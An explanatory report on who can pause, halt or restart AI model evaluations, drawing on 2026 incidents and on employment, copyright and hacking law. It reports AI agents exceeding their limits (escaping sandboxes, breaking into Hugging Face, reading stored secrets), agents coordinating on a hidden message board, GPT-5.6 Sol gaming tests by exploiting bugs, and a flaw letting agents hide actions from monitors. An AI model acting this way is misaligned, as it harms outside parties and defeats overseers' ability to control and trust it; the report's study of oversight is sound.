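# Who can stop an experiment on an AI model: researcher judgement and company control

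## Who builds, owns, runs and stops an experiment on an AI model

An evaluation is an experiment that measures what an AI model can do or how it behaves, before or after release. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use evaluations to find out whether a new model could, for example, help a beginner make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. The company normally owns the model and the computers, and the researchers who build, train or test the model are mostly its employees. So a researcher who thinks an evaluation has become unsafe, even if they are right, may need the agreement of someone with the power to stop it.

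Company policies rely heavily on these tests. Twelve companies had published a safety framework by the time METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, issued *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A safety framework sets out which risks a company tests for, what it does about them and who decides. Nine of the twelve companies also specified when they test, typically during training, before release and again afterwards.

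The tests can themselves be dangerous. To find out the most a model can do, testers remove protections that the public version has, give the model tools, and set it problems that reward persistence. These steps make an evaluation both more informative and riskier, which is a large part of why it is hard to decide whether to stop one.

### One evaluation, from request to report

OpenAI has published enough to trace a cybersecurity evaluation through the company. The request comes from a company policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which requires every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release to go through a set of automated tests first. Some of this may have changed, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

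The team that trained the model supplies a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point during training. For this kind of test, the copy should rarely refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal would hide the ability being tested.

A separate team of testers picks the tasks and runs them. One of OpenAI's test sets, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security holes, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. The model works through each task as an agent, using a command line and other tools to take many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI runs the test without the classifiers (filters) that block dangerous cyber activity in the public product.

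Infrastructure staff build and maintain the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent off the internet and out of the company's other systems. Security staff monitor what happens inside it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers of monitoring at OpenAI. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and human responders get an alert when something may need their attention.

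The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how people interpret them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the report and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. The chief executive also wants the result, because a launch is waiting for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Amazon policy under which testers report a crossed danger threshold to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president who runs the team developing the model.

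An outside evaluator may also be involved. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model, access to the model's raw written reasoning, a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it depends on companies for access before release.

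### Pausing, halting and modifying

Pausing a run means suspending it for review, halting it means ending it, and modifying it means changing its tasks, access, safeguards or length while it continues.

Anthropic paused all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, the day it began reviewing old transcripts and found some in which its model Claude may have reached the internet. During the pause, the company built a classifier that detects escape attempts, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests into stronger sandboxes. It then restarted the tests, as described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

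The scope of a stop matters. Anthropic's classifier ends one task, while the decision of 23 July covered every cyber evaluation in the company. A responder who sees many agents misbehaving at once needs a stop with a scope between these two. After its own incident, OpenAI began developing tools to halt work by type of workload, type of agent or evaluation task. In November it announced a similar product, Control Room, and its *Safety* page lists a post about it as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads".

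### Five powers

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop are held by different parties, with no structure to connect them. Control over a single experiment is divided further, into five powers: to start a run, to modify it, to pause or halt it, to discard or publish its results, and to decide on release.

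Starting a run takes a copy of the model, computing power and permission to use both. An outsider can test a public model without asking anyone, as METR has done with several Chinese models, but can test an unreleased one only if the company grants access. Permission may come with conditions. Anthropic now asks outside partners who run cyber evaluations to check the sandbox before every evaluation and to confirm that each task is solvable.

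Whether anyone needs to stop a run often depends on whether someone can modify it. A tester who can cut off network access, or add an instruction that forbids access to certain systems, may remove a danger in minutes. But changes partway through a run make its score harder to compare with earlier ones, so a company has a legitimate reason to restrict them.

Even at the largest companies, it has been unclear who may pause or stop an experiment. In the August 2026 report, OpenAI said that staff who receive its most severe alerts may end the experiment concerned. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. In the same report, OpenAI said it still had to clarify who has the right to decide on pausing, ending and approving a restart. Someone who can stop a run may have no say over whether it restarts.

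The power over results includes deciding what counts as a result. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade. METR got about 11.3 hours when it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of the three figures robust and published them all with that warning, but a less scrupulous tester or a hurried manager could have reported only one.

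A company may also control what is published about an experiment. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve it, but they could drop out before agreeing to the use of their private information, and readers would not have known.

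OpenAI's framework leaves release decisions to the chief executive, whose decisions the board can reverse, and Amazon's policy leaves them to senior leadership. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the company's November 2026 pause in the general release of new advanced models in an essay, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. In METR's 2025 comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting plans to deploy a model and eight had conditions for halting its development. Conditions for stopping an evaluation are not among the nine common elements that METR compared.

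Different people can hold different powers over the same experiment, as in this invented case. Ines tests models at a company that plans to release one in ten days. On Friday she launches 400 copies of it on a set of hacking tasks. On Saturday she notices that one copy is scanning internet addresses unrelated to the test. Ines is allowed to start runs but do little else. She cannot remove the network tool, because company rules fix the tasks and tools to keep scores comparable. She knows the command that stops all 400 copies, but nobody has told her she may use it, and her manager will ask for the score on Monday. Tomas, the security engineer on call, has permission to halt anything on the network, but he has never seen this evaluation and cannot tell whether the scanning is part of it. The manager decides whether Saturday's results count, and neither Ines nor Tomas has any say in the release.

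Ines has the means to stop the run but lacks stop authority, the recognised power to pause or halt an experiment without first getting someone else's consent. Tomas has that authority but lacks the knowledge. A company could fix either problem fairly cheaply, but it would first have to notice that they are different.

### Reasons for stopping

The clearest reason to stop an experiment is danger to outsiders. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, Claude models undergoing evaluations gained unauthorised access to real computer systems whose owners had never agreed to take part in an experiment. This happened because someone had misconfigured an outside partner's test environment, which gave the models access to the internet.

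A security failure can justify stopping an experiment before anyone outside is harmed. If one copy of a model finds a hole in the sandbox, a thousand others may be about to do the same. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and needed several. A researcher who discovers that this one layer has failed has no reason to wait for harm before stopping the experiment.

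Invalid results are probably a more common reason to stop an experiment. METR found that a run full of cheating can provide very little evidence of a model's ability. This is usually not urgent, and the tester can let the run finish and then discard it. But a broken test can become dangerous. Anthropic warns that when a target is offline or a task has no solution, agents often look for another way to complete the task, which may take them outside the test.

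An experiment can break the law without endangering outsiders, though the two often overlap. Entering a computer system without permission is a crime in many countries even if the intruder damages nothing. An evaluation could also break the law less visibly, for instance by using personal data that the company has no right to hold. A researcher in that position has to consider their own legal risk as well as the company's.

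The last reason is harm to the model itself. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that a model might have experiences or interests that matter morally, though nobody currently knows how to settle the question. For anyone who takes that possibility seriously, a test that puts a model through something like prolonged distress calls for at least a change of design. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* would not help such a researcher, because it defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An intrusion into one outside company would normally fall below that threshold too. OpenAI has other safety measures for lesser harms, but its best-known policy may not cover a researcher's reason for stopping a run.

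### What the researcher sees and what the company knows

The first argument for letting researchers stop a run is that the person reading the transcripts may see trouble hours or days before a committee does, and an agent can do a lot in an hour. But being close to the run doesn't guarantee good judgement. About two weeks before agents in OpenAI's evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on-call staff investigated suspicious activity and decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

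The company is responsible for everything its models do, and it may have information that would change the researcher's mind. METR, for example, could not determine from its own measurement how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was, so it relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. An employee on one team can lack context too. An apparent escape may be a planned exercise in which security staff have asked the model to try to get out, a check that Anthropic recommends before a cyber evaluation. But the company may also have no such information and simply want the score, and the researcher may be unable to tell which is true.

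A stronger argument for company control is that an evaluation is itself a safety measure. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a researcher who halts a cybersecurity test may prevent one accident but leave the company unaware of an ability that the public will encounter later. The testing schedule increases this risk. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, from the personal newsletter miclchen, reports that METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August, and that OpenAI released the model on 7 August. A one-week pause in July would have pushed those results past the release date unless OpenAI had postponed it.

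This is a stronger reason against halting a test than against pausing it. If the release waits for the test, a pause causes a delay, but the company still gets its answer. If the release goes ahead regardless, the company knows less at launch, and the researcher who asked for the pause may have made things worse. So whether a researcher can safely stop a test depends partly on a decision about the launch date that somebody else makes, often weeks earlier.

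## How decisions to stop were taken in 2026

The best-documented decisions about stopping an evaluation are OpenAI's, because they ended in a break-in that the company had to explain publicly. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents taking ExploitGym, its hacking test, compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the research group Redwood Research.

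Staff at OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before the break-in: in late May, on 27 June and on 7 July. The published accounts do not describe a manager refusing a worried researcher's request for a halt on any of these occasions.

### Late May: a team notices

By 26 May, agents in OpenAI's research environment had reached the internet, which they should not have been able to access. They were also leaving notes for each other on a shared internal service, which OpenAI calls a message board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw some of the internet access. OpenAI does not say in its August accounts which team this was, whom they told, or whether they could have paused anything. The leaders who ran the company's next serious response, on 5 July, did not know about the board.

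Some of this activity took place in training runs, so acting on it might have meant pausing training, which usually costs more than pausing a test. Pausing training might also have done more good, because OpenAI was then training the research model that later led the break-in. Staff later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during the run. OpenAI thinks that training reinforced this behaviour, so by July the company was testing a model that had already practised it.

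### 27 June: the run continues

On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the message board and moving through the network. On-call staff then advised that the run did not have to be stopped.

OpenAI's word "advised" does not make clear who could stop the run. The on-call staff may have had the authority to stop it and chosen not to, or they may have been making a recommendation to someone else. Axios wrote that the staff "determined" that the run could go on, which sounds more like a decision. If someone else accepted their advice, OpenAI has not said who.

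This call was hard to make because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a responder who sees an attack has to work out whether something has gone wrong or the test is simply running. Tomas, the security engineer in the invented case, had the same difficulty. The responders also seem not to have known the most serious fact, which was that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service the evening before. According to OpenAI's account, responders found evidence of this only on 5 July.

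Still, the responders knew that agents that were supposed to work alone were communicating with each other and moving around the network. The ExploitGym instructions that METR examined, from the July runs, limited each agent to one specified weakness. If the June instructions were similar, this behavior was well outside the test, and pausing for a day to ask the evaluation's designers about it would have meant little more than a late score for OpenAI.

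### 5 to 7 July: a stop and a restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the shared service and it stopped working. While restoring it the next day, responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise and opened a security incident. They took the service offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI told METR that it also paused some evaluations over the next few days while it investigated.

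Somebody at OpenAI could stop evaluations, and did so quickly once the problem looked like a security breach. The decision to restart mattered more. Staff brought a rebuilt version of the service online on 6 July, with the known weakness fixed, and the company approved new experiments on 7 July. OpenAI has not identified a decision owner, a named person who answers for a decision to start, continue or stop an experiment.

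Whoever approved the restart could rely on a repair but probably did not know the history. The repair fixed a piece of software, but OpenAI still had a model that looked for weaknesses. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access implied for containment. The May team had seen the board, and so had the June responders, only eight days before the July incident. The leaders in charge of the July response did not know that the board existed or why communication between agents mattered. Rebuilding the service also cleared the board, although staff had preserved the old storage.

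Someone who knew all this might have approved one small run and watched it closely. OpenAI researchers instead launched several large ExploitGym experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest runs in METR's data began.

The company could also have modified the evaluation. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident came from those 198. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. Removing the unsolved tasks or cutting the reasoning budget might have taken away much of the agents' motive to cheat. But a tester who wants to know the most a new model can do will want the tasks that earlier models failed. OpenAI describes these patterns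 as findings of its investigation, so the people who restarted the tests may not have known about them.

### 8 to 20 July: the break-in and the response

By OpenAI's account, nobody at the company knew about the break-in while it was happening, so nobody there could decide to stop it. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour.

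METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators. METR thinks some outside process probably killed these runs, though it did not examine how each one ended, and OpenAI offers no explanation in its technical report. Perhaps someone at OpenAI ended them for an unrelated reason. Hugging Face staff cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

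Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems and took control of a machine outside their test environment. OpenAI writes that it stopped the runs shortly after investigating the alert, but does not say how long the investigation took or whether the responders had to wait for anyone's approval.

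Stopping all use of the research model's family took much longer. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs, connected the activity to Hugging Face and notified Hugging Face. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped the model's remaining training and use. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still in use. To stop a model completely, even someone with full authority needs an accurate list of where it is running.

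### Authority, information and judgement

A run that should be stopped can continue because the person who wants to stop it lacks the power, because the person with the power does not know enough, or because someone with both the power and the knowledge makes the wrong decision. These failures need different remedies, and the published evidence is better for some than for others.

Lack of information is the best-supported explanation. OpenAI admits that its leaders in July did not know about a message board that two groups of its staff had already seen. It also admits that it was not running its reasoning monitors on the evaluations that went wrong.

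There is some evidence of an error of judgement on 27 June. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the accompanying post it wrote that they "should have", which is a stronger admission. The post also lists weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings among the causes of the incident. But OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts staff had investigated and rightly dismissed. The response on 27 June may have been a reasonable decision with a bad outcome if there were hundreds, but it looks careless if there were two or three.

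There is little evidence that researchers lacked the authority to stop experiments. OpenAI admitted that it still had to clarify these powers, which suggests that the old rules were vague, but neither of its August accounts describes anyone asking for a stop and being refused. It is unclear whether the May team lacked the power to act, raised the matter without success, or thought it minor.

This case is awkward for both sides. Giving researchers the authority to stop would have helped only if someone had wanted to use it, and on 27 June the people closest to the alert reviewed the activity and recommended letting it continue. Company leaders did no better with the restart, which they handled with less information than some of their staff had.

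Outside investigators could have settled more of this, but OpenAI did not ask them to. It limited their study to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response. It could also remove any non-public information from the text, apart from a high-level description of the terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. METR found the staff forthcoming and reports that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text says so. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting choices, but it stands by its findings.

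A LessWrong commenter responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The criticism is fair on the question of who decided what, because the public account of the decisions of 27 June and 7 July still comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which made them. CrowdStrike, a security company, did help to validate OpenAI's key findings, and OpenAI (2026) said that its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the company's review.

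### OpenAI's new rules, applied to the old dates

OpenAI's plan for future incidents includes a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, such as unauthorised coordination between agents, and a set response for each level of severity. Such a plan would probably have helped in May, because the team would have had to report what it saw, however minor it seemed.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a problem. Responders then have 30 minutes to rule out a false positive, so a pause should come within an hour of the flag. On 19 July, under the old process, the pause came five and a half hours after the alert.

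Whether the rule would have required a pause on 27 June is less clear, because it depends on what "false positive" means. The responders attributed that alert to agents in a hacking test. If a false positive means that nothing happened, the alert was real and they would have had to pause. If it means that nothing worrying happened, they could have dismissed the alert, as they did. OpenAI does not define the term in its August accounts, and a responder under pressure to keep a test going has a reason to prefer the second reading.

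Under the rule, researchers are among the people who can pause a run, because OpenAI pages its research teams along with safety and security, but this depends on an alert. If an employee notices a concern without an alert, the plan is for someone to triage and escalate it, and it does not say that the employee may pause the run in the meantime. OpenAI is also building a system that ends evaluations when nobody answers a page, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. These would help when people are slow to respond, but not with a restart like the one on 7 July, where the approver needed to know what other staff had seen. The plan will specify who approves a restart, but it does not yet say what that person has to find out first.

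### The halts that companies ordered

Once OpenAI's leaders knew about the break-in, the company ordered stops far larger than any researcher could have ordered. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how, immediately after the incident, the company paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. A significant number of jobs involving Astra, its next major model, were still on hold on 18 August, so the pause has no single end date.

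OpenAI delayed the release of Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, because of a threshold the company had written down in advance. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in its *Preparedness Framework*. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. Axios thought it might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The release began on 3 September, AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

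On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on its latest models intended for release. It gave the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI did not give the dates or say who had ordered it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted that run on 28 August.

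These measures caused long delays to research, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. This is part of the case for leaving such decisions to the company, which can weigh one run against all the others and has to bear the consequences. A researcher with authority over one evaluation could not have rebuilt the sandboxes that every team was using.

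Researchers may have influenced OpenAI's August pause without having formal power over it. Chief executive Sam Altman explained the pause by saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety work. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that even more researchers would have left without a pause. This is an outsider's interpretation, and OpenAI has not said whether any researcher asked for the pause.

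OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dates the episode to 20 September. Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted 11 days at most. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments and fixed the flaws they found.

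OpenAI thus set the conditions for its own restart and checked for itself that it had met them. There is some reason to want an outside check, because on 22 October METR and Redwood reported several further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

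In late September, OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests. The tests found a problem and the company acted on it, which is the outcome that defenders of company control have in mind. However, withholding a model that the public has never used is easier than interrupting a test that everyone is waiting for.

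On 23 July, Anthropic paused all its cyber evaluations before it had established what had happened. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had let one evaluation continue despite having firmer evidence of misbehaviour. But Anthropic had a warning that OpenAI's staff lacked, because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident on 21 July. Anthropic's pause came too late to prevent the three intrusions it later disclosed. The pause lasted less than six weeks, as the company had restarted the tests by 31 August, when it published its account.

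In February, Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training if a model became too capable for the company to control. In mid-August it said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, Axios reported. It did not pause general releases until November.

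## Finding out what ownership lets the researcher do

The companies could order the halts of 2026 because they owned the models and employed the researchers. In the United States and the European Union, training a model or designing the test it is taking gives a researcher almost no legal say over what happens next.

### Code, inventions and secrets

Copyright normally belongs first to the person who creates a work, but the US Copyright Act treats the employer as the author of a "work made for hire", which includes what employees write as part of their jobs (U.S. Copyright Office, *Circular 30*). The employer owns all the rights unless both sides sign a document that says otherwise (U.S. Copyright Office, *Chapter 2*). An author who transfers rights to a publisher can sometimes end the transfer after 35 years, but the U.S. Copyright Office notes that this does not apply to works made for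 hire.

EU law has a similar rule for computer programs. Under Directive 2009/24/EC, only the employer may exercise the economic rights in a program that an employee writes as part of the job or on the employer's instructions, unless a contract provides otherwise. Depending on the country, the employee may keep a personal right, such as the right to be named as the author, but that would not help anyone stop an experiment.

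In US law, by contrast, an invention belongs first to the inventor, so companies acquire it through employment agreements in which staff assign (sign over) what they invent. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, limits these agreements. Under section 2870 of its Labor Code, a company cannot claim an invention that an employee develops entirely in their own time and without the company's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets.

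The exceptions remove most of this protection for an AI researcher. The company can still claim an invention that relates to its business or its planned research, or that results from work the employee did for it. At a company that builds AI models, a better way of testing them would almost certainly relate to the business, even if the researcher worked it out at home in their free time. In a dispute, California Labor Code section 2872 requires the employee to prove that the protection applies.

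A researcher is more likely to own an invention made after leaving the company. In 2020 the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, ruled that a clause giving a company called Whitewater the later inventions of a former employee was invalid under California law, according to *California Law*, a summary by the law firm Manatt. But a researcher who owned a patent on a testing method could at most stop the company from using that method, and the company could still test the model in other ways.

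Trade-secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. Unpublished test results, internal safety reports and unreleased models can qualify. An employee who helped create the secret has no right to disclose it, and the duty to keep it usually continues after the job ends.

### Who owns the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. It is unclear whether anyone holds a copyright in the weights.

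In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that US law probably does not protect weights. Copyright requires a human author, and although people choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the individual numbers. It also excludes procedures and systems, and weights are arguably just a very long procedure for turning an input into an output.

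The best counter-argument is an analogy with ordinary software. Copying a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, is infringement even though hardly anyone can read it, and a person who downloads a model copies the weights in full. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code comes from code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. They also doubt that a company could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, because the company owns little of that data and gathering everything available takes no creative selection. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether the trainers' choices make them authors.

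Book authors may have a claim too. Researchers can sometimes extract long passages of books from a model, which suggests that the weights encode those passages. The US Copyright Office considers anything contained in the weights a fixed copy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that if the Office is right, creating the model could itself infringe the rights of the books' authors, but that the Office cited no case to support its view.

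This uncertainty doesn't help an employee. If choosing the data and the training method counts as authorship, the company is the author, because its employees made those choices as part of their jobs. If nobody is the author, the employee has no copyright to claim, and the company still controls the model through its servers, contracts and secrecy.

### Access to a system and authority over it

Ines, the tester in the invented case, was able to stop all 400 copies of the model but didn't have permission. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, treats looking at a system differently from damaging it, which matters for someone in her position.

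A tester who only reads logs she is allowed to open, even for a reason her manager dislikes, probably does not break the Act. Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that employees with legitimate access do not break the Act by violating a workplace computer policy, unless there is evidence of code-based hacking.

The same court, the Third Circuit, later considered who can give permission in *United States v. Eddings* (2025). A woman had stopped working for a charity but kept reading a board member's email, and a friend used what she found to demand money. The court threw out the friend's conviction because the charity had not yet done anything to withdraw the woman's access. The judges reasoned that only an employer can grant or withdraw permission to use its computers, so an employee's own view of what the job requires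 is irrelevant.

Deliberate damage carries more legal risk. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an IT manager with full access to his company's network was angry about a friend's dismissal and spent a weekend deleting more than 600 files and disabling backups. He argued that he was authorised to do so because his job included deleting files and taking systems offline. The Fifth Circuit upheld his conviction, holding that the Act forbids intentional damage when the person had no permission for "that particular act of damage".

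The Act defines damage to include any impairment to the availability of data, a program or a system. Read literally, this could cover ending a run without permission, because the program is then no longer available. Prosecution seems very unlikely, though, for a researcher who halts agents that are attacking a real company, reports it at once and preserves the logs. Thomas, by contrast, told the FBI that he was frustrated and wanted to make his replacement's job harder. The Fifth Circuit also suggested looking at the expected norms of a system's use when someone has general authority to impair it, which should help a tester who routinely stops runs. Still, a sentence of written permission would protect the researcher better than any of these arguments.

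### Refusing to continue

Dismissal is a more realistic risk than prosecution. Most US employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason unless a contract or law prevents it.

The closest precedent for a researcher who objects to an experiment is *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), a case in the Supreme Court of New Jersey. Grace Pierce was the only doctor on a team developing a liquid drug for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, which some people then suspected of causing cancer. The team had agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Then the marketing division apparently told the team to go ahead with the existing formula, and everyone except Pierce agreed. Her supervisor took her off the project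 after she objected, and she resigned, believing that the company was demoting her.

The court assumed in her favour that she had lost her job because of the dispute. It also gave New Jersey employees a new right not to be dismissed for refusing to do something that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy". Such a mandate can come from statutes, regulations and sometimes a professional code.

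Pierce lost anyway. She had called saccharin controversial but had not claimed it was harmful, and the company could not test the drug on people until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it. She relied on the Hippocratic oath, which the judges found too general to forbid this research. They predicted chaos if one doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued, because her colleagues might in good conscience disagree.

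An AI researcher would have the strongest case if the run were breaking the law. California courts also allow claims by employees who lose their jobs for refusing to take part in a crime, as the New Jersey judges noted. An employee whose manager ordered her to keep running agents that had broken into another company could cite the hacking statute. If she only thought the sandbox looked weak, and her manager disagreed, her case would be much closer to Pierce. The same would probably be true if she knew only what OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June, when the agents were moving through the company's own network.

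But there is a good reason not to apply the decision to AI unchanged. The judges relied heavily on the FDA, which had to review Pierce's work before it reached any patient. No US agency has to approve an AI evaluation before it starts, and an agent can reach an outsider's computer within hours. A court that accepted this difference might give more weight to a researcher's objection, though she would still need to identify a law or a sufficiently specific rule. New Jersey has since passed a whistleblower statute that covers even staff whose job is to find hazards in products, according to WHYY's *Quality-control workers gain protection under NJ's whistleblower law*.

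Even if Pierce had won, the majority's rule would have protected only her own refusal to do the work, and would not have let her stop the rest of the team.

### Copying evidence and withholding results

A researcher who fears that nobody will believe her may want to copy the logs. The Third Circuit's 2025 decision makes a hacking claim less likely if she could already open them, but the company can still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement or misuse of trade secrets. The court held that passwords are not trade secrets because they have no independent economic value, but logs of an unreleased model's abilities would probably be worth more to a rival than a password. IPWatchdog's *Third Circuit Narrows Scope of CFAA and DTSA Claims Against Former Employees* (2025) reports that the court also noted that employers have many other kinds of claim.

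Federal law provides one narrow protection. Under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability under trade-secret law, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who sues over retaliation can also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in court under seal. Contractors and consultants count as employees, and companies must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*. The immunity does not excuse obtaining the material through unauthorised access.

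Suppose Ines suspects that the scanning she saw on Saturday was an illegal intrusion. The immunity covers her if she shows the log to a lawyer, but not if she gives it to a journalist or tells an official about a test that was dangerous but lawful. The second gap is serious for AI because much of what worries researchers breaks no law. Whistleblower statutes cover some of these reports.

Withholding a result is harder to defend. The result belongs to the company, and an employee who refuses to hand it over gives her manager ordinary grounds to dismiss her. Deleting it could be worse, since the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers damage to data and Thomas's offence included deleting files. If she thinks the result is misleading, she is much safer delivering it with her objection attached, as METR did with its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

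### Academics and authors of open models

Academics often sign away their inventions too. Caltech's agreement, for example, has the same California exception for inventions that staff make in their own time. The difference is that a company does not employ the academic who tests its model. The academic can stop their own test at any time by sending no more requests, and nobody at the company can order them to continue.

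An academic who discovers something alarming cannot halt the company's tests or withdraw the model from other users, and may know little about what the company is running internally. The company can also cut off the academic's access. By 2024, companies had suspended accounts, but Henderson and Lemley knew of none that had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use. They think such terms discourage good-faith research. An access agreement can also restrict publication, as METR's agreement with OpenAI did.

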